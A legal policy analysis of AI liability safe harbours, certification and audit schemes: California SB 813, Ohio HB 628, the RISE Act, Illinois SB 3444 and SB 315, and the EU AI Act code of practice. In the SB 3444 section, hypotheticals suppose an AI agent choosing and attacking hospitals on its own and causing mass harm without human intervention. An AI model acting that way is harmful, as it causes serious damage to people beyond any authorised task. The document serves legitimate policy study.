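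Staff also thought the bill would discourage companies from looking for dangers in the certified systems they used, since a company's knowledge of a flaw might help a plaintiff prove intentional misconduct. Ketan Ramakrishnan worries that ordinary lawsuits have the same effect, and the bill would not have solved that problem.

Oversight of the certifiers was also weak. The attorney general had to approve at least one certifier but could not change its plans, and certifiers would audit their own independence from the industry. Fathom told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations were qualified to become certifiers, and that it was one of them. In its *Open Letter* supporting the bill, Fathom states that it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier AI companies, but as a certifier it could have earned fees from the companies it assessed.

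Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that the protection was unnecessary. A company could already tell a court that it had met a certifier's standards, and good standards would help its case. The bill would make a difference mainly when the standards were too low, and injured people would then bear the losses from the certifier's mistake.

A coalition of technology and children's groups gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down an airliner. The developer would be protected unless it had meant to bring down the plane, even if officials had already begun action against its certifier. The coalition wanted the state to regulate AI developers directly, the way it regulates makers of other dangerous products.

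Industry groups also opposed the bill, for different reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were unclear, and that the attorney general's office lacked technical expertise. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted California to use established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Both thought the bill gave industry too little say in the new certifiers' work.

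Trade groups opposed the scheme even though it was voluntary and offered their members near-immunity. They may have expected it to become compulsory in practice, or thought the lawsuits it prevented posed little threat. Their opposition is weak evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic would have done, since trade associations also represent many companies with no reason to seek certification.

A group of academics and AI policy experts replied that the technology was changing too quickly for ordinary government agencies, and that independent experts could update standards faster while still answering to public officials. McNerney similarly promised strong standards without "endless red tape". These arguments support using private experts but do not explain why an injured person should lose the right to sue.

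McNerney agreed at the April hearing to weaken the protection, and the committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 0. The new version, dated 1 May, gave certified developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care and no longer protected other companies that used their systems. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a plaintiff could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, so it was worth little to developers. Most of the legal protection was gone within five weeks of McNerney proposing it.

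The bill then stalled for the rest of the year. In Axios' *Bill spotlight*, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said a new version would offer a different type of legal protection, and that he expected similar bills in other states. He said certification would create "a system of less risk than the industry standard", though it would not eliminate risk.

When McNerney amended the bill on 5 January 2026, he removed the presumption without replacing it. A new state commission would now approve the certifiers, which the bill renamed independent verification organisations (IVOs). TechNet still objected that the scheme "lacks clear incentives", according to *SB 813* (2026), a briefing for senators by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses. Fathom argued that IVOs would help companies manage legal risk and build trust, and compared them to the private bodies that set accounting standards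 and certify green buildings. The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7 on 27 January.

The June version created two levels of safety standard. Ordinary AI auditors could check whether a system met California's legal requirements, and IVOs would assess whether it went substantially further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, lists Oakland Privacy and Mothers Against Media Addiction among the supporters. The plaintiffs' lawyers and the children's groups that had fought the original protection no longer appear among the opponents. The remaining opponents were business groups. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about medicine, transport, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. TechNet warned that companies would face conflicting standards in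 different states.

At that hearing, McNerney accepted an amendment on how courts should treat audits. Under the amendment, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor assessed the system under one of the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The final law includes this sentence with small changes, but not the commission or the two levels of standard.

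### What companies gain under the final law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how organisations can qualify as IVOs and when they should lose that status. The law does not require AI companies to hire an IVO.

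The sentence about audits adds little to the common law and closely resembles the Florida appeals court's wording in the *Nicosia* lift case. The Consumer Attorneys made the same point in 2025 when they called the original protection unnecessary.

An audit could even help a plaintiff. Under the final text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit took place is relevant, whatever the auditor found. If an auditor had warned the developer in the hospital example about a weak misuse filter, the hospitals' lawyers would want the jury to see that warning. Companies do get one small reassurance, which is that failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself make them liable.

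Companies therefore need other reasons to seek an assessment, and the most obvious is to win customers. CIO Dive reports that many businesses already have outside firms audit their AI systems voluntarily. An audit can reassure a hospital or bank that is choosing between models. In 2025 the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff suggested that winning the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of a reward on its own. Ball thought a government-backed certificate could matter more to AI companies than an ordinary fine. But California has weakened this incentive by requiring the agency to state publicly that it does not endorse any AI system.

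A companion law, AB 1405, may make audits easier to buy and trust. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Trade groups that opposed AB 1405 had described the existing market for AI audits as "virtually non-existent", with no common procedures and too few resources for complex work. They wanted a framework that would hold auditors accountable for misconduct and negligence.

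Some companies may also want to prepare for compulsory audits. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that she thinks more audits will be required or expected. In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a bill that would require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. A federal discussion draft from June would require them to hire a licensed IVO. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. OpenAI also welcomed the two California laws but said it would prefer a federal requirement. These companies may find audits easier to accept when their competitors must pay for them too.

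Removing the legal protection may also make certifiers stricter. Under the March 2025 bill, a certificate from a lenient certifier would have blocked a lawsuit as well as one from a strict certifier, so companies would have had reason to choose the lenient one. An assessment now has value only if customers, juries or regulators take it seriously. The final law lets companies pay their own IVOs at market rates but bans payments that depend on the result. An IVO might still assess a client leniently to keep its business, but a reputation for doing so would make its assessments harder to sell.

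### Bills in other states

Virginia's bill never offered AI companies any legal protection. As introduced, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) would have had the state's technology agency license IVOs. A House committee draft in February added limits on liability, but only for the state, its officials and its advisers. The same draft clarified that developers did not have to seek verification. The trade group Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill as a "mandatory" regime that would add complexity without clear evidence of better safety.

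A Senate committee then replaced the licensing scheme with a study, which both chambers approved by large majorities. Fathom (2026), which announced in April that Governor Abigail Spanberger had signed the bill, called Virginia the first state to advance the IVO model through legislation. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) only directs a legislative commission to examine whether such a scheme would work and what it would cost, and to report by 1 November 2026.

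Connecticut's legislature went a little further in May 2026 by passing a bill that includes a voluntary trial of IVOs. Fathom describes the trial as a framework in which expert organisations assess whether AI products meet safety standards that the state sets.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* stayed closest to the original bargain. The attorney general would license each IVO to check for particular risks. If an IVO had verified an AI system for a risk and someone was then injured as a result of that risk, the court would presume that the defendant was not liable. For example, verification against cyberattacks would help the developer in the hospital case but not in a suit over bad medical advice.

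The presumption would be very hard to overcome. The plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than the usual "more likely than not", that misconduct occurred and caused the injury. Misconduct under the bill includes recklessness, misleading the IVO, hiding newly discovered risks from it and failing to make the corrections it orders, but not ordinary carelessness. The hospitals could therefore win by proving that the developer had concealed a known flaw in its filter and that this led to the attack, but not by proving that it had carelessly failed to notice the flaw. Although the bill calls this a rebuttable presumption, it works more like immunity with exceptions, and it is far stronger than the presumption California considered in May 2025.

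The Ohio bill also includes a version of collective revocation. The attorney general must revoke an IVO's licence if a system it verified causes material harm of the kind it was supposed to prevent, although the IVO may get a chance to fix the problem first. All of its clients would then lose the presumption, but only for later injuries, because the presumption depends on whether the IVO had a licence when the injury happened. If the hospital attack exposed a careless IVO, future victims would find it easier to sue, but the hospitals would still face the presumption.

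The Ohio Legislative Budget Office's *H.B. 628, Fiscal Note* identifies protection from lawsuits as a possible reason for companies to seek verification, which the bill does not require. Lawmakers held two hearings in March 2026. Fathom testified in favour, and the Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation* committee records also list Gillian Hadfield as a witness. The bill was still in committee in May, according to the House's *House Bill 628* page.

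## Protection from lawsuits in return for publishing safety information

Ohio's bill would at least make a company hire an outside organisation to check its systems, but two other American bills asked for little more than published documents about companies' models. The RISE Act, a federal bill from June 2025, would protect developers from claims when doctors, lawyers and other professionals rely on an AI system that makes a mistake. Illinois SB 3444, filed in February 2026, would have protected developers from claims over the largest disasters. Neither bill has become law. OpenAI backed the Illinois bill but disavowed its legal protection within weeks.

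### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* in the US Congress on 12 June 2025. It would make an AI developer immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. A learned professional is someone who holds a licence or certificate, owes clients a duty of care, and exercises independent judgement when using tools.

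The bill defines developers broadly to include companies that train or modify an AI product and companies that sell someone else's product under their own brand. A startup that put its name on a medical assistant built from another company's model could therefore qualify.

The bill does not cover consumer uses. The parents suing OpenAI in California could continue their case, because they say the tapering schedule came directly from ChatGPT and not from a doctor who had consulted it. The hospitals in the malware example could also sue, because the criminal was not a professional serving a client.

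The bill defines an error as output that is false, misleading or incomplete in a way that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, or a failure by the product to do something it is claimed to do. Negligence law requires companies to guard against foreseeable harm, so the immunity would remove the claims that patients and clients are most likely to win.

In return, the developer must publish two documents before it deploys the product. The model card describes the training data, the testing methods and results, the intended uses, the limitations and the safeguards against errors. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including the system prompt (text the model receives before the user's question), any "constitution" used in training, and the guidance for people who rate the model's answers. The developer must also give professionals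 clear documentation of the product's known limitations, the ways it fails and the tasks it suits.

The bill requires the model card to be at least as rigorous as those of industry peers, so a card with little detail would be enough if every developer published one like it. Common law does not let an industry set its own standard in this way, as the court held in *The T.J. Hooper*, a case involving tug owners. The rule could also raise standards, because once a few leading developers published more, the rest would risk losing their immunity. No agency would compare the cards, so a judge would probably have to do it after someone was hurt.

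Developers may redact the model specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and they must justify each redaction in writing. Published prompts and failure modes also help attackers (VentureBeat, 2025), yet a developer that hid part of its system prompt because criminals might exploit it would apparently lose its immunity.

A developer must update its documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a new and serious way the product fails. Suppose it learns on 1 March that its medical assistant confuses two drugs with similar names. If a patient is hurt on 15 March, the developer is still immune unless it was reckless. If a patient is hurt on 10 April and the developer has not published the update, it loses its immunity only if the missing update caused the injury, for example because a doctor who had been warned would have checked the name. This rule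 is more lenient than the one VentureBeat reported, under which a developer that misses the deadline loses its immunity.

The deadline is also generous for products that change often. A company that released a new version every month could keep its documents one version behind almost permanently. The duty to report a failure starts when the developer discovers it, so a developer that does not look for failures has nothing to report.

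Immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. The bill would also let people sue under state law over fraud, knowing misrepresentation or conduct outside professional use, but would otherwise override state law. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that states currently take different approaches to harm from AI in professional work.

### What remains of professionals' liability

The RISE Act does not change malpractice law, so doctors and lawyers would remain liable for their own carelessness. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, presents this as the bill's purpose. Professionals would have to verify an AI system's output and take responsibility for their advice, and developers would give them the information they need to do so. Lummis denies that the bill grants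 "blanket immunity".

Whether an injured person gets compensation would then depend on whether the professional should have noticed the error. Say an AI system recommends ten times the safe dose of a common drug and a doctor prescribes it. A careful doctor would have caught the mistake, so the patient can sue the doctor. But if the system fails to flag a drug interaction that few doctors know about, the doctor may have done nothing wrong. The patient could still sue the developer for careless testing under ordinary law, but under the RISE Act would probably recover nothing from either the doctor or the developer.

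The bill could also leave professionals paying for developers' mistakes. A doctor who owed damages might want the developer to contribute, but the developer's immunity from civil liability would probably prevent this.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published the *AI 2027* scenario about rapid AI progress, advised Lummis's office on the draft and tentatively endorsed the bill. VentureBeat reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's policy lead, had three reservations: a company could accept liability and keep its specifications secret, 30 days could be too long to wait in a crisis, and companies might redact too much. He wanted companies to explain why each redaction served the public interest, whereas the bill only requires them to explain why the information is a trade secret.

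His point about opting out applies to any voluntary arrangement, but it matters especially here because the immunity is worth little to a company that sells mainly to consumers. Such a company has little reason to publish safety information.

The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, listed no cosponsors for the bill in April 2026. In July, PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* still showed it in the Senate commerce committee with no recorded activity. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

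### Illinois SB 3444

State senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), on 4 February 2026. The bill applied to any developer that had trained, or started training, a frontier model. It defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations or whose computing cost exceeded $100 million.

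The protection covered only "critical harm", which the bill defined by both size and cause. The model had to cause or materially enable the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to come about in one of two ways:

- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or
- through conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person had done it.

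The hospital malware attack would not qualify, even if it destroyed $2 billion in property, because a human criminal directed it and malware is not one of the listed weapons. It would qualify if an AI agent had chosen and attacked the hospitals by itself. Ball's shield against suits over user misuse would cover the attack directed by a human but not the one by an AI agent acting alone.

A developer that had met the bill's publication conditions would be liable for a critical harm only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Families of the dead could no longer win a lawsuit against it by proving negligence alone.

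For smaller harms, ordinary negligence law would still apply, so a developer could face less liability for negligence when the damage is just above the threshold than when it is just below. Suppose an AI agent acting alone causes $900 million in property damage and the developer has a 30% chance of losing in court. Its expected liability is $270 million. If the damage is $1.1 billion, its expected liability for negligence is zero. A developer that shut the agent down early enough to reduce the damage from $1.1 billion to $900 million would therefore expose itself to a lawsuit. In court, the developer would have a reason to argue that the damage was above the threshold, while the victims would want to show that it was below.

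Ball suggested giving companies the most protection for smaller accidents, but SB 3444 gave them the most protection for the largest. One argument for protecting companies from the largest claims is that no company could pay them, so the threat of a lawsuit adds little deterrence. But the bill's protection began at $1 billion, and in May 2026 Anthropic was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $900 billion. Even where companies cannot pay, Shavell's work supports compulsory safety rules, which SB 3444 did not contain.

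### What SB 3444 asked developers to publish

A developer had to publish a safety and security protocol and follow it before releasing the model. The protocol had to summarise:

- how the developer tests for critical harms;
- the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, and what it might do if a model reaches them;
- its safeguards, and how it judges whether they work;
- whether and how it uses outside assessors;
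- how it protects unreleased models from theft or tampering;
- how it monitors models that it runs itself; and
- how it decides that a model needs further assessment.

When it released the model, the developer also had to publish a transparency report summarising the test results and what it had done about any risks.

These conditions left almost everything to the developer. It could choose its own tests and thresholds, and it could satisfy the item on outside assessors by stating in its protocol that it used none. It could redact anything necessary to protect security, trade secrets or proprietary information. Unlike the RISE Act, the bill did not require a written justification for redactions or prohibit redacting information about safety.

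A developer did not have to publish these documents for a model if it reasonably expected no material difference in capabilities or risks between that model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. It could also qualify for legal protection in other ways, such as accepting the European Union's safety rules or signing a testing agreement with a federal agency.

The whole Act would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers. Companies would then lose their protection in Illinois even if the federal rules offered no protection. The bill did not explain how much overlap would trigger this, or what would happen to a lawsuit over a disaster that happened before the federal government adopted its rules. A developer deciding whether to release a risky model could not count on the protection lasting.

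### A carelessly run safety test

Suppose a developer promises in its published protocol to test each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the score passes a threshold. Staff run the test, but a software bug records many dangerous answers as refusals. Nobody reads a sample of the answers, though doing so would have exposed the bug within an hour. The model scores below the threshold, and the company reports this result and releases the model without extra safeguards. Terrorists then use it to make a biological weapon that kills 150 people.

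Under ordinary negligence law, the families have a reasonable case, because the protocol shows that the company foresaw the danger and considered the test important. The families must still prove that an accurate score would have led the company to add safeguards, and that those safeguards would have stopped the terrorists. If the families prove both, they can recover full damages.

Under SB 3444, the case would depend on what it means to adhere to a protocol. The company would argue that it ran the test it had promised. The families would reply that a broken test does not count, but the bill did not specify how carefully a developer must follow its own rules. If the court sided with the company on this point, the families would lose, since nobody at the company knew about the bug.

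The result could be different if the company had promised in its protocol that staff would read a sample of the answers. Skipping that step would clearly breach the protocol, and the company would lose its protection. A developer would therefore be safer with a vague protocol than with a detailed one, and the bill required only a "high-level summary".

Carelessness after release would matter even less. Suppose the test worked properly, but staff neglected the monitoring described in the protocol and missed the terrorists' account. The company would keep its protection, because the bill required it to follow the protocol only until it released the model.

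The RISE Act would not affect this case, because terrorists are not professionals serving clients. It would matter if a similar bug had spoiled a test of medical advice, and doctors using the model had then seriously injured 150 patients with wrong doses. The developer would be immune if it had published its documents, although the patients could argue that a model card based on a broken test was less rigorous than other developers' cards. SB 3444 would not apply to the patients' claims, because the case involves no weapon and doctors made the decisions.

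| Result of the careless test | Ordinary negligence law | RISE Act | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists kill 150 people with a biological weapon | Developer pays if the families prove carelessness and causation | Same as ordinary law | Developer probably pays nothing |
| Doctors injure 150 patients with wrong doses | Developer and careless doctors may both have to pay | Developer probably pays nothing, but careless doctors may have to pay | Same as ordinary law |

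Both bills would make recklessness the main question in the cases they cover. If an engineer had noticed the odd scores and emailed a manager, who released the model anyway, the victims might win under either bill. They would probably lose if nobody had looked at the scores. Ramakrishnan worries that ordinary lawsuits give companies a reason not to investigate, and both bills would strengthen that reason.

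### OpenAI's support and retreat

A Wired report made OpenAI's support for SB 3444 public in April 2026, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, interpreted this as a change of strategy, since OpenAI had until then mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. An OpenAI spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

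Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). His description overstates the bill's reach, because ordinary law would still have applied to smaller harms and most misuse by criminals. Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required public safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable for some injuries to children.

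Legal experts were just as critical of SB 3444. Gabriel Weil told Munis that companies would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said companies engaged in highly dangerous activities typically face strict liability. Courts have not yet classed frontier AI this way, so her comparison may imply too strict a standard, but the bill also fell well below the ordinary negligence standard. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time".

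In May, OpenAI changed its position. In written testimony obtained by Transformer and reported in *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the bill's liability safe harbour. She wrote that OpenAI had testified for the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety and a path towards national standards, and that some people had taken the company's silence on the safe harbour as an endorsement.

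That explanation is hard to reconcile with the text of SB 3444, which did not require any developer to publish a protocol or a transparency report. Publishing them was only a condition for getting the protection, as was signing a federal testing agreement. Without the safe harbour, almost nothing in the bill would have had any effect. Cunningham had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI".

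The bill never came to a committee vote. Its official status page, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the committee deadline three times and then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the rival bill, by then renumbered SB 315, before the legislature passed it (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

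The new law requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to have safety frameworks and annual outside audits. The law firm McDermott's summary, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, explains that state authorities will enforce the law and that it gives individuals no right to sue over violations. SB 3444 would have limited lawsuits much more, by taking away the right to bring an ordinary negligence claim.

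OpenAI and Anthropic therefore accepted stricter duties than SB 3444 contained and gave up the chance of immunity. Their endorsements of SB 315 suggest that Illinois didn't need to offer immunity to get safety documents published. The endorsements don't prove that companies would volunteer for audits without a reward, because SB 315 also binds the two companies' largest competitors, and both companies may have expected it to pass anyway.

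As Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* recounts, the California and New York laws, both passed in 2025, already required transparency reports and safety frameworks when Cunningham filed his bill. Illinois would therefore have gained little by giving up its residents' claims, since the documents it got in return would have been much like those that companies already had to write for other states. The RISE Act also asks for system prompts and instructions to raters, which those laws don't require.

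### Whether a published protocol is an adequate one

Published safety information tells readers what a company says it does. In the biological weapons example, a reader of the protocol would learn that the company tested for the danger and that the model passed, but would not find the bug in either document.

Outsiders would struggle to judge even an accurate report. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a blueprint for federal AI rules that relies on severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and outside audits, and concluded that these depend on methods that do not yet exist. If two developers use different tests and thresholds for biological risk, and each reports that its model is below its own threshold, a reader cannot tell which model is safer.

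The same problem affects audits. The Illinois law delays its audit requirement until 2028, which gives people time to develop the necessary expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. An auditor with access to the model's answers could still have found the bug in the example by reading them, without a new science of evaluation.

How much publication helps also depends on who reads the documents. A hospital choosing a medical AI system can compare model cards, and a doctor who knows that the system confuses two drugs can check for that error. This is the best argument for the RISE Act, and it fits Segerson's finding that markets reward safety when buyers can judge it. The argument weakens as AI systems take on work that professionals cannot easily check. It barely applies to SB 3444, because the people who might die in a biological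 attack did not choose the model and could not protect themselves by reading its safety protocol.

For those people, publication is useful mainly if someone can act on it. A regulator could order changes to a weak protocol, or a jury could decide that a careful company would have done more. SB 3444 gave no regulator the power to order changes, and in the worst cases it prevented juries from making that decision.

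Legislators could make the protection conditional on an adequate protocol, but someone would have to decide what is adequate. If a court decided after a disaster, the company would face much the same uncertainty as in a negligence case, so the protection would be worth little to it. If an agency or private certifier decided beforehand, the company would know whether its protocol qualified, but the protection would no longer depend on publication alone.

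Legislators could instead require companies to publish safety information. That would remove most of the disadvantage in court that a company faces when it publishes and its rivals do not, without taking away anyone's right to sue.

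## Following the EU code of practice to show compliance

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, including compulsory safety work for developers of the most capable models. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice as a simpler way to show that they have met these duties. Most of the leading Western developers have signed the code, although it does not protect them from lawsuits by injured people.

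### From legal duty to proof of compliance

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Article 53* generally requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the potential to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from cyberattacks.

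These duties are broad. For example, a developer must assess the risk that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the Act does not list the tests to run. Article 56 therefore asks the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to encourage codes of practice with more specific measures. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code for general-purpose models, drawing on more than 1,600 written submissions, according to the European Commission. They finished in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all developers of general-purpose models, and a chapter on safety and security for those whose models carry systemic risk.

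Developers can rely on a code only after officials have assessed it. Article 56, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, required the AI Office and a board of member state representatives to judge whether the code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. They decided that it did, and the Commission published its opinion on 1 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*.

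Suppose the developer in the biological weapons example signs the code. It writes down how it will test for the danger and how much risk it will accept, runs the tests, and reports the results to the AI Office. If the AI Office asks how it has complied with Article 55, the developer can show that it took these steps. Officials have already accepted the code, so the developer does not have to argue that the steps are suitable in principle, only that it carried them out properly. That would be hard to show if a software bug had recorded dangerous answers as refusals.

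### Why the code does not create a presumption of conformity

Under Article 53(4), developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, meeting a harmonised standard, or using other adequate means that the Commission then assesses. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Developers of models with systemic risk have the same three options under Article 55(2).

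Only the harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity. The Commission must assume that a developer who meets the standard also meets the legal duties it covers. Article 40 contains the general version of this rule, which the EU has long used for products such as toys and machinery.

Some commentators treat the code as having the same legal effect as standards. A LexisNexis summary, for example, states that following a code affords a "presumption of conformity" until standards are ready. The wording of the Act does not support this. Article 53(4) allows developers to "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance, but the next sentence gives the presumption only to those who follow standards. Recital 117 in the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, makes the same distinction.

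The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also say that meeting a standard grants the presumption, "as opposed to adherence to a code of practice". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the guidelines follow the Act's text closely on this point.

The difference could matter if a developer follows every step in the code but the AI Office thinks its tests for biological risk were too easy. If the developer had met a harmonised standard for such tests, the AI Office would have to start by assuming that it had complied. Under the code, the AI Office can treat the developer's adherence as evidence of compliance and still conclude that Article 55 required more.

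A signatory that follows the code is probably safe, because the Commission would find it awkward to fine a company for following a code it had declared adequate. Most disputes are likely to be about whether the company followed the code. A presumption of conformity would not help in those disputes, since it applies only once a company has met the standard.

The Commission describes the code as a temporary tool until harmonised standards exist. Companies that want stronger legal protection therefore have a reason to help write the standards.

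### What companies gain by signing

Signing mainly changes how the Commission supervises a company:

| | Signatory | Company outside the code |
|---|---|---|
| Showing compliance | Can rely on the measures in the code | Must report its own measures and explain why they are adequate |
| Supervision | Commission focuses on whether the company follows the code | May get more requests for information and for access to its models |
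| First year, to August 2026 | Commission assumed good faith if some measures were late | No such promise |
| Fines | Commission takes commitments under the code into account | No code commitments to take into account |

The good-faith promise gave signatories no extra protection from fines in the first year, because the Commission could not fine any developer of a general-purpose model until 2 August 2026. The promise mostly reassured signatories that the AI Office would help them catch up and would not treat a late measure as a broken commitment.

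It is also uncertain whether following the code would reduce a company's fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to take commitments in a code into account when it sets a fine, but does not require a discount. In its guidelines, the Commission says only that it "may" treat commitments as a mitigating factor, and only if the company has implemented them.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), this would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. If Alphabet had a 1% chance each year of receiving a €9 billion fine, a 10% reduction in that fine would be worth €9 million a year. But a company that has implemented its commitments is unlikely to face the maximum fine.

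Signing the code also reduces routine paperwork, which may matter more. A company that doesn't sign has to explain how its measures satisfy the Act. The European Commission suggests doing this with a "gap analysis" that compares those measures with the ones in the code. The company may therefore have to study the code anyway and justify each departure from it. The AI Office also expects to ask companies that haven't signed for more detail, including about changes they make to a model after releasing it.

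A company can leave out a chapter when it signs the code, and it then loses the benefits of signing only for the duties that chapter covers. It can also withdraw its signature at any time, after which it must prove compliance by other means, but its legal duties stay the same. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version.

These rewards are modest compared with immunity from lawsuits, but the AI Act already binds developers whether or not they sign. Even a small saving can therefore make signing worthwhile, as in Segerson's model when a compulsory rule is certain. The same rewards might not attract any developers in a country without such a law.

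### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral AI and the German developer Aleph Alpha. An older version of the page listed 28. Eight small organisations have since disappeared from the list and one has joined, but no frontier developer has left.

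Meta is the most prominent company to refuse to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, announced the decision in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond the Act, and would hold back the development of frontier AI in Europe. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list of signatories either.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. xAI said it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation.

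Copyright commitments may also carry more legal risk than safety commitments. Authors, publishers and record companies are already suing AI developers over training data, and they could cite a broken commitment in court. A company that has no objection to safety testing might therefore decline to sign the copyright chapter, although xAI did not give this as its reason.

Google signed despite sharing some of Meta's concerns. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a company thinks the code is well designed, because the company may have signed only because it expected not signing to be worse.

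Signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help companies apply the code consistently. A published handbook contains its rules and list of members. If two developers disagree about when a new version of a model needs a fresh risk assessment, they can use the taskforce to agree on an interpretation with the regulator before either risks a fine. This benefits signatories, but it also lets them influence how the regulator interprets the code.

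### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91, evaluate a model under Article 92, and require a company to change a model or remove it from the market under Article 93. If a company offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. To gather evidence, the AI Office launched a tool for whistleblowers and a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

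The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. That is more companies than have signed the code, so some recipients must be non-signatories.

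According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that some developers did not receive the requests because officials had already been in close dialogue with them. This suggests that a company's recent cooperation can matter as much as signing the code. It also fits the AI Office's stated approach, which is to prefer technical discussions and use formal powers when those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

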